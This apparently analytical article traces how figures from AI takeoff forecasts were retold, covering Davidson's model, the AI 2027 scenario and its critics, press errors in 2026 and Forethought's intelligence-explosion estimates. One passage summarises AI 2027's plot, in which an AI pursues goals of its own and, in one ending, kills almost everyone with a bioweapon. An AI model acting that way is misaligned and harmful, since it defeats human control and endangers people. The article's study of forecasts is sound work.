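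None of the retellings makes clear that the simulation deploys AI as soon as it is capable, though the script does say that the model omits training data. In the interview, Davidson gave a historical example of delay, saying that offices took decades to move from paper records to computers because they had to retrain staff and get customers to fill in forms online. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, but they don't apply the point to Davidson's model. Leaving out the simulation's assumption of immediate deployment matters most to readers who want to know about employment, who are also the most likely to notice a figure about "jobs".

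The table compares the main retellings with the report's summary on Open Philanthropy's site.

| Source | Milestones | Range for the duration | Condition | Omitted delays | Model or author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (the report) | AI could readily automate 20%, then 100%, of cognitive tasks at 2020 values | 0.8 to 12.5 years (model); 0.3 to 20 (author) | Full automation by 2100; current methods | Lists them | Both, in separate tables |
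| Astral Codex Ten | 20% to 100% of "jobs", later "the economy" | None | Current methods; no deliberate slowdown (footnote) | Says that real use needs adaptation | Author |
| 80,000 Hours (interview) | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks at 2020 values | Even odds either side of three years | No deliberate slowdown | Discusses past delays in adopting technology | Author, citing the report |
| Good Ventures | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | None; says one year | None | None | Author's intuition |
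| Future of Life Institute (episode page) | 20% to 100% "automation" | None | None | Has a chapter on bottlenecks | Doesn't say |
| Liu and Writer | 20% to 100% of human labour | 10 months to 12 years | Current methods | Mentions training data only | Model |
| Sarma and colleagues | Human-level to superhuman AI; then two stages of AI research | "A few years rather than decades" | "A wide range of assumptions" | Discusses delays elsewhere | Model |

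The report and the most detailed popular account of the model both had room for a range, but only the video gave one in a form that a newcomer could repeat. The model's median and Davidson's own are nearly the same, but their slow-end estimates differ by more than seven years, so it matters which one a writer credits when quoting the slow end.

### How far the figure travelled

The three-year figure seems to have circulated mostly among specialists. Two web searches and a search of one news collection found no newspaper or magazine article that used it, and the news collection returned only Alexander's essay. Two searches of research preprints found the RAND report and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which lists Davidson's report in its references. These five searches could have missed an isolated use in print, but they would probably have found a figure that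 journalists quoted often.

People in those circles copied the early wording unchanged. The page on Davidson in a wiki about the Astral Codex Ten blog repeats the sentence about "20% of all human jobs" word for word. Readers of that page see Alexander's version of the milestones without the explanation of "can automate" that followed it in the essay.

Hurried reporting can't explain most of these changes. Alexander had read the draft closely enough to ask Davidson why its curves flatten at the end, and Davidson supplied the one-year line himself.

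## AI 2027: a most likely year read as a prediction

The year in the title of *AI 2027* appeared in national newspapers, while Davidson's three-year duration was little discussed outside specialist circles. The AI Futures Project published the scenario in April 2025, and by the authors' count almost a million people visited its website within weeks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI until 2024, led the project. Scott Alexander, who had also written about Davidson's model, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

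The story runs from mid-2025 to 2030. AI systems get steadily better at programming until, early in 2027, they take over the coding at a fictional American company called OpenBrain. They then automate the rest of its research, and by December 2027 OpenBrain has superintelligence. China has stolen one of the company's models and is only months behind. When signs appear that the AI has goals of its own, a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down. AI 2027 has an ending for each choice. In the one its writers thought more likely, the company keeps racing, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company takes a few months to switch to a safer design, and its AI turns out to share human goals.

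Lifland said on the podcast AXRP that the team gave AI 2027 two endings partly because they worried a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. The endings offered alternative outcomes, but the scenario had no alternative version of the date.

### The takeoff forecast behind the story

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 with five research appendices, on computing power, timelines, takeoff, security and the AI's goals. The takeoff appendix starts from a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding work of an AI company's best engineer, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Two milestones lie between it and superintelligence: an AI that does the work of the best human researcher with the same advantages in speed and cost, and an AI researcher vastly better than any human.

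For each step, AI 2027 gives a guess at how long people would need with no help from AI and no increase in training compute, and guesses at how much AI would speed up the research at the start and end of the step. A simulation combines these guesses. The ranges below run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Step | People alone | Speed-up from AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 15% chance of no time at all; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5-fold, rising to 25-fold | 0.3 years (0 to 0.95) |
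| Superhuman researcher to superintelligent researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25-fold, rising to 250-fold | 0.3 years (0.04 to 56) |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250-fold, rising to 2,000-fold | 0.16 years (0.01 to over 100) |

In the middle row, 19 years of human work would take about nine months at a constant 25-fold speed-up and about four weeks at a constant 250-fold one. The simulation raises the speed-up gradually, so its median of just under four months falls between those two figures.

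The median for the whole takeoff is 13 months, from March 2027 to April 2028. As in the invented two-stage forecast, the medians of the separate steps add up to less, here nine months. Takeoff in the story also lasts nine months, from March to December 2027, so the story most people read has a faster takeoff than the median in its appendix. The 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, which means a takeoff of three months to more than 70 years.

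The inputs to the AI 2027 takeoff forecast are rough estimates. AI 2027 uses three methods to estimate how much a superhuman researcher would speed up progress, which gave 417-fold, 26-fold and 24-fold. Its authors felt that 417 was too high and settled on 25. The other two methods rest on informal polls and small surveys, including one of eight AI researchers whom the authors knew. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch expected slower progress, with medians of 0.55 years for the first step and one year for the next, compared with 0.3 years for each in AI 2027. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

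The appendix's dates are also conditional on a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, an assumption taken from the story. Lifland, who wrote the appendix with Kokotajlo, didn't expect even AGI until 2031.

The AI 2027 scenario is not a run of the takeoff model. Kokotajlo and his colleagues used a simplified version of Davidson's model for an early practice scenario, which they scrapped. The published takeoff appendix came late in the writing. On AXRP, Lifland said that the appendix informed how far apart the milestones fall, but that making takeoff twice as fast or slow would have meant rewriting much of the scenario. He described the timelines and takeoff appendices as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning.

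### How 2027 got into the title

Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027 when work on the scenario began in January 2024. He and Lifland define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland wrote the first draft, although his own median was 2038 at the time.

Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, mainly because of a forecasting argument that Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, had developed for the project. His mode, the single year he thought most likely, was still 2027. The team considered moving the story back a year but decided that rewriting it would take a lot of time and change none of the implications.

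The AI Futures Project later published both men's past medians for AGI. The last row below adds the shift of about a year and a half that they announced in April 2026.

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (drafting begins) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 (newspaper stories) | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

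The authors said in the first footnote on the scenario's front page that their medians were somewhat later than 2027. Kokotajlo told the journalist Kevin Roose the same thing in an interview, and Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo later wrote that he hadn't expected people to make such a big deal of it.

A detailed story tends to come out faster than its author's median. One commenter compared it to planning a project. The listed steps might add up to four months, but a sensible estimate is six, because something usually goes wrong. No particular delay is likely enough to belong in the plan, but together they push the median later. Lifland described a similar problem with surprising events. An event with a 3% chance of happening each month probably won't happen in any given month, but it has a 52% chance of happening at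 least once in two years. A story built from the most likely event at each point leaves out both the delays and the surprises.

Forecasts on public prediction sites had the same lopsided shape. In 2025, the graphs of predicted AGI arrival dates on Metaculus and Manifold peaked around the end of 2027 but had medians in 2031. A gap between the peak, or mode, and the median is normal for this kind of question.

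Some readers still objected to the choice of year. One wrote that, given medians of 2028 and 2031, the story should have been set in 2029 or 2030, and that using the most likely year felt "a bit disingenuous". Lifland answered that using the mode is fine if it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about it. He added that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view rather than an average of the team's, though he could reasonably have pushed for a date between the two. His test is fair for people who read the scenario, but people who see only the title miss the explanation of how the year was chosen.

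### Criticism of the model's presentation

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of the timelines appendix that was almost as long as the appendix itself. In forecasting when the superhuman coder would arrive, the AI Futures Project assumed no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or companies, and no serious disruption to supply chains.

One of its two methods extends a trend in what METR calls the time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long people take) that AI can complete at a given success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic each put about 40% on an ordinary exponential trend, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals. They put another 40% or so on a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time for all later doublings is limited:

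4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On this curve the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. A reader tested this by changing the starting horizon in the forecast's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder in the simulation was still mid-2026, though the median was 2035.

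The test shows that the early peak came more from the shape of the curve than from the evidence about current AI. This matters for a project whose title is a most likely year, because a mode can stay early even when the median has moved almost a decade later. titotal accepted that such a curve could be a fair approximation over a short period, but found the arguments for it weak and objected that the model included no uncertainty in the curve's key number, the 10%. The flaw weakens the support for 2027, but the year itself came from Kokotajlo's median, before the model existed.

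titotal's broader complaint was about appearance. Many people write stories about future AI, but this one came with graphs, code and the names of expert forecasters, which may be why people treated it as serious research. Yet the appendix gave almost no equations, and parts of the code didn't do what the text described.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it, and agreed to remove one of the appendix's arguments. He and Kokotajlo then accepted that titotal had found some mistakes and communication problems, promised to fix most of them, and paid a $500 reward. They rejected the main charge because they thought it was reasonable to publish a model with that level of polish, and that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility. Lifland had already revised the model in May after other feedback, which lengthened his timelines "noticeably but not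 greatly".

The argument then turned to whether the critics held everyone to the same standard. In the comments on *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, an essay about the exchange, one participant argued that titotal's post relied on rhetorical tricks far more than the scenario did. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the point about appearance. The disclaimer about intuitive judgement would have answered it better at launch, but the authors only added it to the takeoff appendix six months later.

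### The dispute over the title

In November 2025, Sriram Krishnan, an adviser on AI at the White House, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, complained that the title "AI 2027" hid the range of dates behind it. Kokotajlo agreed that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. He pointed out that the authors' timelines had been longer than 2027 when they published, and gave his current view as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

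Kokotajlo was reluctant to rename the scenario but conceded that the team might have to. He called renaming it an expensive way of drawing attention to something they had been saying from the beginning. He preferred to write a post explaining how the forecasts had changed, and to add a second scenario set around 2032 to represent Lifland's median. The team had run a survey to help choose the name AI 2027. One author recalled that it hadn't been their own first choice, and that the team would probably have changed it if an early reviewer had objected.

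People who disliked the title argued that it should be the most accurate summary possible, because many people will remember nothing else. One commenter countered that the year would hardly matter. In their view, if AI is plainly transforming the world by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the title against the authors, and if it isn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have spared them criticism.

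The commenter's argument concerns the authors' reputation and doesn't help someone who took 2027 as a forecast in 2025 and planned around it. A subtitle such as "one of the most likely years" would have been easy to add and would have reached more people than the footnote did.

### The newspaper stories of January 2026

At the end of December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its old models with the AI Futures Model. The group says the new model predicts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did. Much of the difference is because the modellers now expect AI to speed up research less before it has taken over all the coding. The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Washington Post* reported on the model, and in January the group accused them of substantial errors. The table lists the alleged errors.

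| Publication | Implied that the authors had been confident in 2027 | Compared an old mode with a new figure of another kind | Presented Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Guardian* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Daily Mirror* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Independent* | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Washington Post* | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Inc* | Yes | No | No |

The headlines support part of the first charge. *Inc* ran "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". In the story, humanity dies out in only one of the two endings, and not until 2030. The *Daily Mirror* promised to reveal "exactly how long is left", although the authors have always said that they can't confidently predict a year. The *Guardian*'s headline gave no year and called the destruction of humanity "possible", so the charge against that paper depends on the article itself.

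The easiest mistake to make with this kind of forecast is to compare two different statistics. The old figure, 2027, was the mode, while the new figure came from running the model once with every input at its median. The group says the *Washington Post* also compared the old mode with the new medians that Kokotajlo had given in a tweet. In both cases, some of the apparent change comes from switching statistics.

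According to the group's record of medians, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, if a bare year means the middle of that year, as it does in the group's graph. Comparing his old mode with his new median instead gives three and a half years, which overstates the change by about a year.

Confusing the two forecasters has a larger effect. The new model's website opened with a forecast made with Lifland's settings, and Lifland expects AGI later than Kokotajlo does. A writer who compared Kokotajlo's 2027 with Lifland's median of January 2035 would report a delay of seven and a half years, three times the actual change.

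The evidence for these two charges is the group's own description of the articles. The authors wrote to the general contact address of each publication. Only one replied, and it denied any error in its article.

The group also accepted some of the blame, conceding that the comparison was "tricky" because it hadn't reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently. The model's website already had an explanation at the top left of whose settings it used, but the group changed the default to Kokotajlo's to reduce confusion. It also added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and published a table that separates the mode, the median and the single run for each forecast. Feedback had shown that other people were confused too, not only the reporters.

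The *Guardian*'s headline verb, "delays", is accurate for the nine months after publication, but over a longer period the forecast dates have mostly moved earlier. Probabilities that Kokotajlo gave in 2018 imply a median of around 2070, and by late 2022 his median was 2027. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021. The shift that made the news was small compared with those changes.

### The forecasts move earlier again

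Three months after the newspaper stories, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reported changes in the opposite direction. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder, the new model's starting point for takeoff, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Newer models had continued METR's fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo. He had thought an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people three years, and he lowered this to one year.

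The group has also compared the scenario with events. In April it estimated that reality was moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, which would bring an automated coder in 2028. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70–90%. The scenario has a superhuman coder arriving 23 months after publication. If events moved at the August pace from publication onward, that would take 26 to 33 months, so the coder would arrive between about June 2027 and January 2028. This is rough arithmetic, and the group's own forecasts also use several other methods.

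By April, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was only about a year later than it had been when he published the scenario. Someone who knew only the January headlines would think he had given up on AI arriving soon.

### Takeoff duration in the coverage

The newspaper stories were about when AI would reach certain milestones, and so were the AI Futures Project's corrections. In a footnote to the corrections, the group says that takeoff is at least as important to forecast but gets "far less attention", and that it focused on timelines because the articles did.

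An article could have covered both when takeoff starts and how long it lasts, since the new model forecasts both. In January, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029 and his median for AGI was December 2030, about a year apart. Lifland's were early 2032 and January 2035, about three years apart. Subtracting medians is only a crude way to estimate a duration, but the two men clearly disagreed about the length of takeoff as well as its start. April's update moved all four dates earlier by roughly the same amount, so the gaps barely changed.

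The August update changed the takeoff forecast. The model now allows for the time needed to train a new AI before developers can benefit from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The same update raised the group's estimate of how fast AI was progressing, so a story about the dates alone would have missed that the takeoff forecast had changed in the opposite direction.

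## Years of AI progress in one year: the Forethought estimates

Some forecasts describe takeoff with a compression figure, a claim of the form "X years of progress in Y months". It compares the forecast pace of AI progress with the recent pace. Unlike a takeoff duration, it isn't tied to a final milestone, so it doesn't show when AI will reach any particular ability.

One of the most detailed estimates comes from Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson now works. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) study rapid progress from AI improving AI software, with no additional computing power. They think this will probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and they put about 20% on it compressing more than ten years into the same time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence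 explosion?* (2026) describes the same loop.

### Where the clock starts

The simulation begins when a company deploys AI that can do all of its AI research. Davidson and Houlden suppose, for example, that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and that each system is as capable as the person and thinks 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times as much research labour. The company's computing power then stays fixed, and nobody pauses to test for safety, check legal risks or work out what the AI has done. Only software improves, which here means algorithms, data, fine-tuning and everything else apart from computing power.

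The 60% is therefore conditional on a company getting this far and continuing without a pause. Someone who gives that a 50% chance would put the overall probability at about 30%. Davidson's 2023 report covers the earlier period, when AI has taken over only part of the work.

Three inputs largely determine the answer, and the authors ran a Monte Carlo simulation across these ranges.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
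|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Returns to software research (*r*) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is how much faster software progress is just after the AI researchers start work than it was in 2020–2024. Five human AI researchers surveyed guessed that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of all progress to software, so they convert this into a software speed-up of 10.

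They also tried a simple economic formula. Having 30 times as many researchers gives only about 30^0.3, or 2.8 times, the progress, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work and experiments need compute as well as ideas. Making each researcher 30 times faster gives 30^0.5, or 5.5 times. Combined, 900 times the labour gives about 15 times the progress. Two other estimates, based on surveys, were 21 and 28. AI 2027's 5-fold speed-up is for AI that is probably somewhat weaker, and the 417-fold figure that its authors thought too high is for AI that is stronger. The median of 8 is near the low end, partly because earlier AI will already have found the easier improvements.

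### Returns to software research

Whether progress speeds up or slows down after the initial jump depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software "doubles" when it improves by the equivalent of running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Once AI does the research, better software also means more research labour. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of effort produces more than a doubling of labour, so the next improvement comes sooner. If *r* is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, so progress slows.

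In the simulation, each doubling of software takes 2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before. The fourth, less important input, *p*, measures how much a larger research workforce speeds up progress. With *p* at its median of 0.3, each doubling is about 3% shorter than the last if *r* is 1.2, 11% shorter if *r* is 2.4, and 15% longer if *r* is 0.6.

Only the first step in the estimate of *r* is close to a measurement. Epoch found that the efficiency of training computer vision systems doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden then adjust that number five times.

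| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: Epoch's computer vision data | 1.4 |
| Efficient training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper (×2) | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning (×1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new scale of hardware with its own easy discoveries (×9/16) | 1.7 |
| Easy ideas run out before full automation | 1.2 |

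The doubling in the second row is a compromise between toy experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. If the other steps stay the same, using 1.7 lowers the final *r* to 1.0, the line between speeding up and slowing down, and using 2.5 raises it to 1.5. The range of 0.4 to 3.6 covers both, but a summary that gives only "*r* = 1.2" doesn't show how close the median is to the line.

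That second row also depends on treating a smarter AI as equivalent to more copies of a weaker one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that, in the usual model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. When a forum reader raised a similar objection, Davidson replied that the model makes two unrealistic assumptions, which he hopes roughly cancel. It converts ability into copies, and it lets extra copies keep helping without limit.

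Phil Trammell questions the second of these in a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page. He argues that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may depend on how well they can divide up their work and combine the results. There is also little evidence from conditions like those in the simulation, because researchers estimate *r* from years when staff and compute both grew steadily, while in the simulation labour jumps 900-fold and compute stays fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the return to research outside steady growth as future work.

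### How far software can go

If *r* always stayed above 1, software would become infinitely good in a finite time, as AI's time horizon does on the superexponential curve that titotal criticised in AI 2027. Davidson and Houlden avoid this by lowering *r* in equal steps with each doubling until it reaches zero at the limits of what software can do. If *r* starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings, and progress then slows.

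The distance to those limits is the weakest input. A person's lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10^24 operations. If training the AI researchers takes 10^28, they learn 10,000 times less efficiently than people, which leaves four orders of magnitude to gain. Davidson and Houlden widen this to a range of two to six. They then add four to ten more for improvements beyond the human brain, such as more relevant data or a better learning algorithm. For data quality alone, they guess a gain of 3-fold to 300-fold. Effective compute has lately grown about tenfold a year, so they count each order of magnitude as one year of progress.

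The high guesses for the brain add up to 14 orders of magnitude, which the authors thought extreme and cut to ten. The text originally gave the sum as 12. After a forum reader pointed out the error, Davidson corrected it and reran the simulation with 16 orders of magnitude instead of ten. The 60% chance of fitting three years of progress into one barely changed, but the 20% chance of fitting in ten years rose by about ten percentage points.

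### Three years that mean six

In 2020–2024 AI improved through both better software and more compute. Davidson and Houlden assume that each contributed half, so a year of software progress counts as only half a year of AI progress. Their simulation holds compute fixed, so all of the improvement has to come from software, and three years of AI progress requires six years of software progress.

The Forethought authors assume that software, measured in equivalent copies, has recently doubled every three months. Six years of software progress at that rate is 24 doublings. To fit them into one year, software must double twice a month, six times as fast as before.

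Both "three years of AI progress in one year" and "six years of software progress in one year" correctly describe that result. Swapping "AI" and "software" makes either phrase wrong, since "six years of AI progress" would double the result and "three years of software progress" would halve it. A "year of progress" here means a year at the 2020–2024 pace, which may differ from the pace a reader has in mind.

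This conversion can also be used to check the published probabilities. The simulation treats each doubling within the range of initial speed-ups as equally likely. The range from 2 to 32 contains four doublings, and about 2.4 of them lie above 6, so there is a 60% chance that the initial speed-up alone is large enough. The last column below repeats this calculation for the other results, as if software progress kept its initial speed and never approached a limit.

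| Result | Software speed-up needed | Published chance | Chance at a constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years in 1 year | 6-fold | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years in 1 year | 20-fold | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years in 4 months | 18-fold | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years in 4 months | 60-fold | 12% | 0% |

The feedback between AI and AI research makes almost no difference to the one-year results, because runs that speed up roughly offset runs that slow down. The well-known 60% comes mostly from the guess about the initial speed-up, so it is poor evidence that progress will feed on itself. The four-month results do depend on the feedback, but they get less prominence.

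The paper gives a second 60% estimate, for the chance that software progress accelerates after the initial jump. Someone skimming the summary could easily attach it to the wrong claim.

The estimate also depends on the half-and-half split. If software accounted for a third of past progress, three years of AI progress would require nine years of software progress. At constant speed, and with the same range for the initial speed-up, the chance of fitting that into one year would be about 46%. If software accounted for two-thirds, the chance would be about 71%.

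Davidson and Houlden tested two changes to the model. Allowing for the time it takes to retrain each new AI made almost no difference. Letting AI's help build up gradually over five years, with higher values for *r* and the distance to the limits, raised the chance of ten years of AI progress in one year from about 18% to 32%. They say their conclusion holds in both versions, though 32% fits the description "somewhat unlikely" but not "about 20%".

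### Guesses that look like evidence

This paper has more warnings near its headline than most retellings of Davidson's 2023 figure had. In the opening paragraphs, the authors call the analysis "necessarily speculative" and say that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence the results. Just below the main table, they write that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". They prefer the looser conclusion that, over a year, AI progress could easily be more than three times faster and could be more than ten times faster, but won't be 30 times faster without a radically new approach to AI.

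They also note that the model leaves out compute growth, which would add to progress. It can't represent a sudden breakthrough, or current methods no longer yielding progress soon after AI takes over the research. It also doesn't show how AI would improve software, for example by producing its own training data. When a forum reader raised the problem of data, Davidson called it one of the biggest weaknesses of the model and of most thinking about intelligence explosions.

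Another reader had a more basic complaint about the paper's form. It ran to 40 pages, with a growth model from economics and a Monte Carlo simulation, but some of its main inputs were guesses. The authors guessed that improving on the brain's learning algorithm might bring a 3-fold to 30-fold gain. The reader asked why the gain couldn't be 300-fold or three million-fold, since known physical limits barely constrain it. The reader expected that most people wouldn't spend hours on the paper and would assume from its appearance that it held much more evidence than it did.

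Davidson answered that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it estimates each input in several ways. He argued that removing the simulation would hide the reasoning and stop other people from trying their own inputs. He agreed that the estimate of the limits was especially ungrounded and that its range should probably be wider, which would put more weight on dramatic outcomes. But he argued that there was some evidence for it, such as how rarely any technology has gained ten orders of magnitude in efficiency.

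He conceded more about presentation. He had repeated the caveats more often in an earlier draft but cut back after reviewers called them excessive, and he now thought he should have ignored that advice. He had also advertised the paper as showing "exactly" how big the explosion would be, and he removed that word.

Davidson has the better case on method. Readers could find the adding error because the individual guesses were published, and a bare "about 60%" would have given them nothing to check. The objection about appearance still stands, because people sometimes quote the number without the warnings. An online bibliography's entry for Davidson and Houlden reads "Probabilistic analysis indicates a 60% likelihood", but they had written "we think" and "probably (~60%)". The entry keeps the number and the unit but presents a judgement as a finding.

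### A singularity within six years

In April 2026 Davidson and Houlden, with the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek, released a working paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, that adds the rest of the economy. It includes research on chips as well as software, and a second feedback loop in which higher output pays for more research and computing power. The abstract describes "a simple simulation" in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, which leads to a singularity within six years.

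"Singularity" here is a mathematical term for the point at which output in the equations becomes infinite. No real economy can reach that point, so the six years show how quickly growth runs out of control in the model. The count starts when AI has automated all software research, and the abstract gives no forecast of when that will be.

Davidson, Halperin and two colleagues explained the assumptions in a column for economists, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Growth becomes explosive if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. If AI took over the same share of tasks in every part of the economy, 13% would be enough. Near that threshold, output might still take many decades to become infinite.

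Both the 13% and the six years depend on a formula in which plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. In an economy with bottlenecks, the tasks that only people can do would hold back everything else, and the extra growth would fade. The column calls the six-year calculation "illustrative" and "back-of-the-envelope", and says in the same sentence that the calculation leaves out bottlenecks.

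The abstract is less clear. Its next sentence says that bottlenecks "do not overturn the result" if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, and a reader could take "the result" to mean the six years. In the column, Davidson and colleagues make the weaker claim that fast automation keeps explosive growth possible, without attaching a number of years to it.

A different number then appeared in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026), a September 2026 interview with Korinek on the University of Virginia's research site. Korinek described the "headline result" of his latest paper, apparently this one, as a possible singularity "within as little as three years" if AI research is fully automated. Neither the abstract nor the column contains a three-year figure. He may have had a faster variant of the simulation in mind, but the article doesn't explain the difference.

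Korinek kept the "if" and the "may", and "as little as" shows that three years is the fast end. According to the web summary of Cole's article, fully automating AI research "could trigger a significant growth explosion within just three years", which makes three years sound like the estimate itself. Neither version includes the 5% automation elsewhere or the missing bottlenecks.

In work by Davidson or his co-authors, "three years" can mean the median length of takeoff (his 2023 report), the amount of progress made in one year (the 2025 paper), or the time to a singularity (Korinek's interview).

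## The September 2026 intelligence explosion paper and its press coverage

Davidson and Korinek also co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper with 22 authors released on 28 September 2026. The other authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They signed in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) noted in *The window for action may close* on the technology site The Next Web. News sites in at least six languages reported the paper within a week.

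The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses "advances that would otherwise take years into months or less". Its authors think one is possible, call the evidence preliminary and want governments to start preparing. Press coverage noticeably changed three of the paper's figures: a year of progress in five weeks, a 2028 date for automating long projects, and the share of Anthropic's research that its AI model Claude leads.

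### A year of progress in five weeks

The five-week figure comes from the paper's main text, which states that "a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks" if AI has taken over all AI research, the returns to research effort (*r*) stay at the levels estimated from past data, and no other bottleneck emerges. Progress would then become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so 52 weeks of progress would take 5.2 weeks.

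The supplement shows where the factor of ten comes from. The authors use a simple equation in which the speed of software progress is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Here *A* is the quality of the software, λ measures how much extra researchers help, β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and *r* is λ divided by β. Two other researchers, Ho and Whitfill, had estimated these numbers for three areas of AI research, with central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of *A* multiplies the speed by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling then takes 76% as long. Progress becomes ten times faster after eight and a half doublings, which the authors round up to nine. The first takes 4.5 months, the recent pace:

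4.5 + 3.4 + 2.6 + … = 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The five-week figure is therefore the pace at the end of the 17 months. Nine doublings at today's pace would take about 40 months, so the average pace over the 17 months is a little more than twice today's.

The speed is also for software alone, though the main text refers to "AI progress" and only the supplement specifies that the 4.5 months counts just software improvements. Davidson and Houlden (2025) attribute half of AI progress to software. On that estimate, if software improved ten times as fast while computing power stayed fixed, AI progress would be only five times as fast, and a year of it would take about ten weeks.

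"No other bottlenecks" is a very demanding condition. The ninth doubling takes about two weeks, while a large training run can currently take three months or more, so developers would have to find most of the later improvements without training a new model from scratch. The paper suggests repeatedly improving one model after its main training run, but says it is unclear how far this can go. If the equation ran for about two more months, software would become infinitely good. The paper acknowledges that such equations break down in the limit and that *r* must eventually fall below 1.

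The calculation makes takeoff look slower by assuming, for simplicity, that the first doubling takes as long as it does now. The AI researchers therefore bring no immediate speed-up, although the authors expect "at least millions" of them. The authors estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (small pieces of text) a day and that AI uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a person one working day. That is the equivalent of 20 million researchers if OpenAI stopped serving customers, and "at least millions" allows for a tenfold error either way. In the Forethought simulation, the median initial speed-up from such a workforce was eightfold.

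The 17 months also depend heavily on *r*. With β kept at its average, reaching a tenfold speed takes about 31 months at the lowest of the three central estimates of *r* and about nine at the highest. An endnote gives the 90% credible intervals, the ranges estimated to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. For two of the three areas, these extend below 1, to 0.7 and 0.4. If *r* is below 1, progress slows after full automation and never becomes ten times faster. The main text says only that "uncertainty is substantial".

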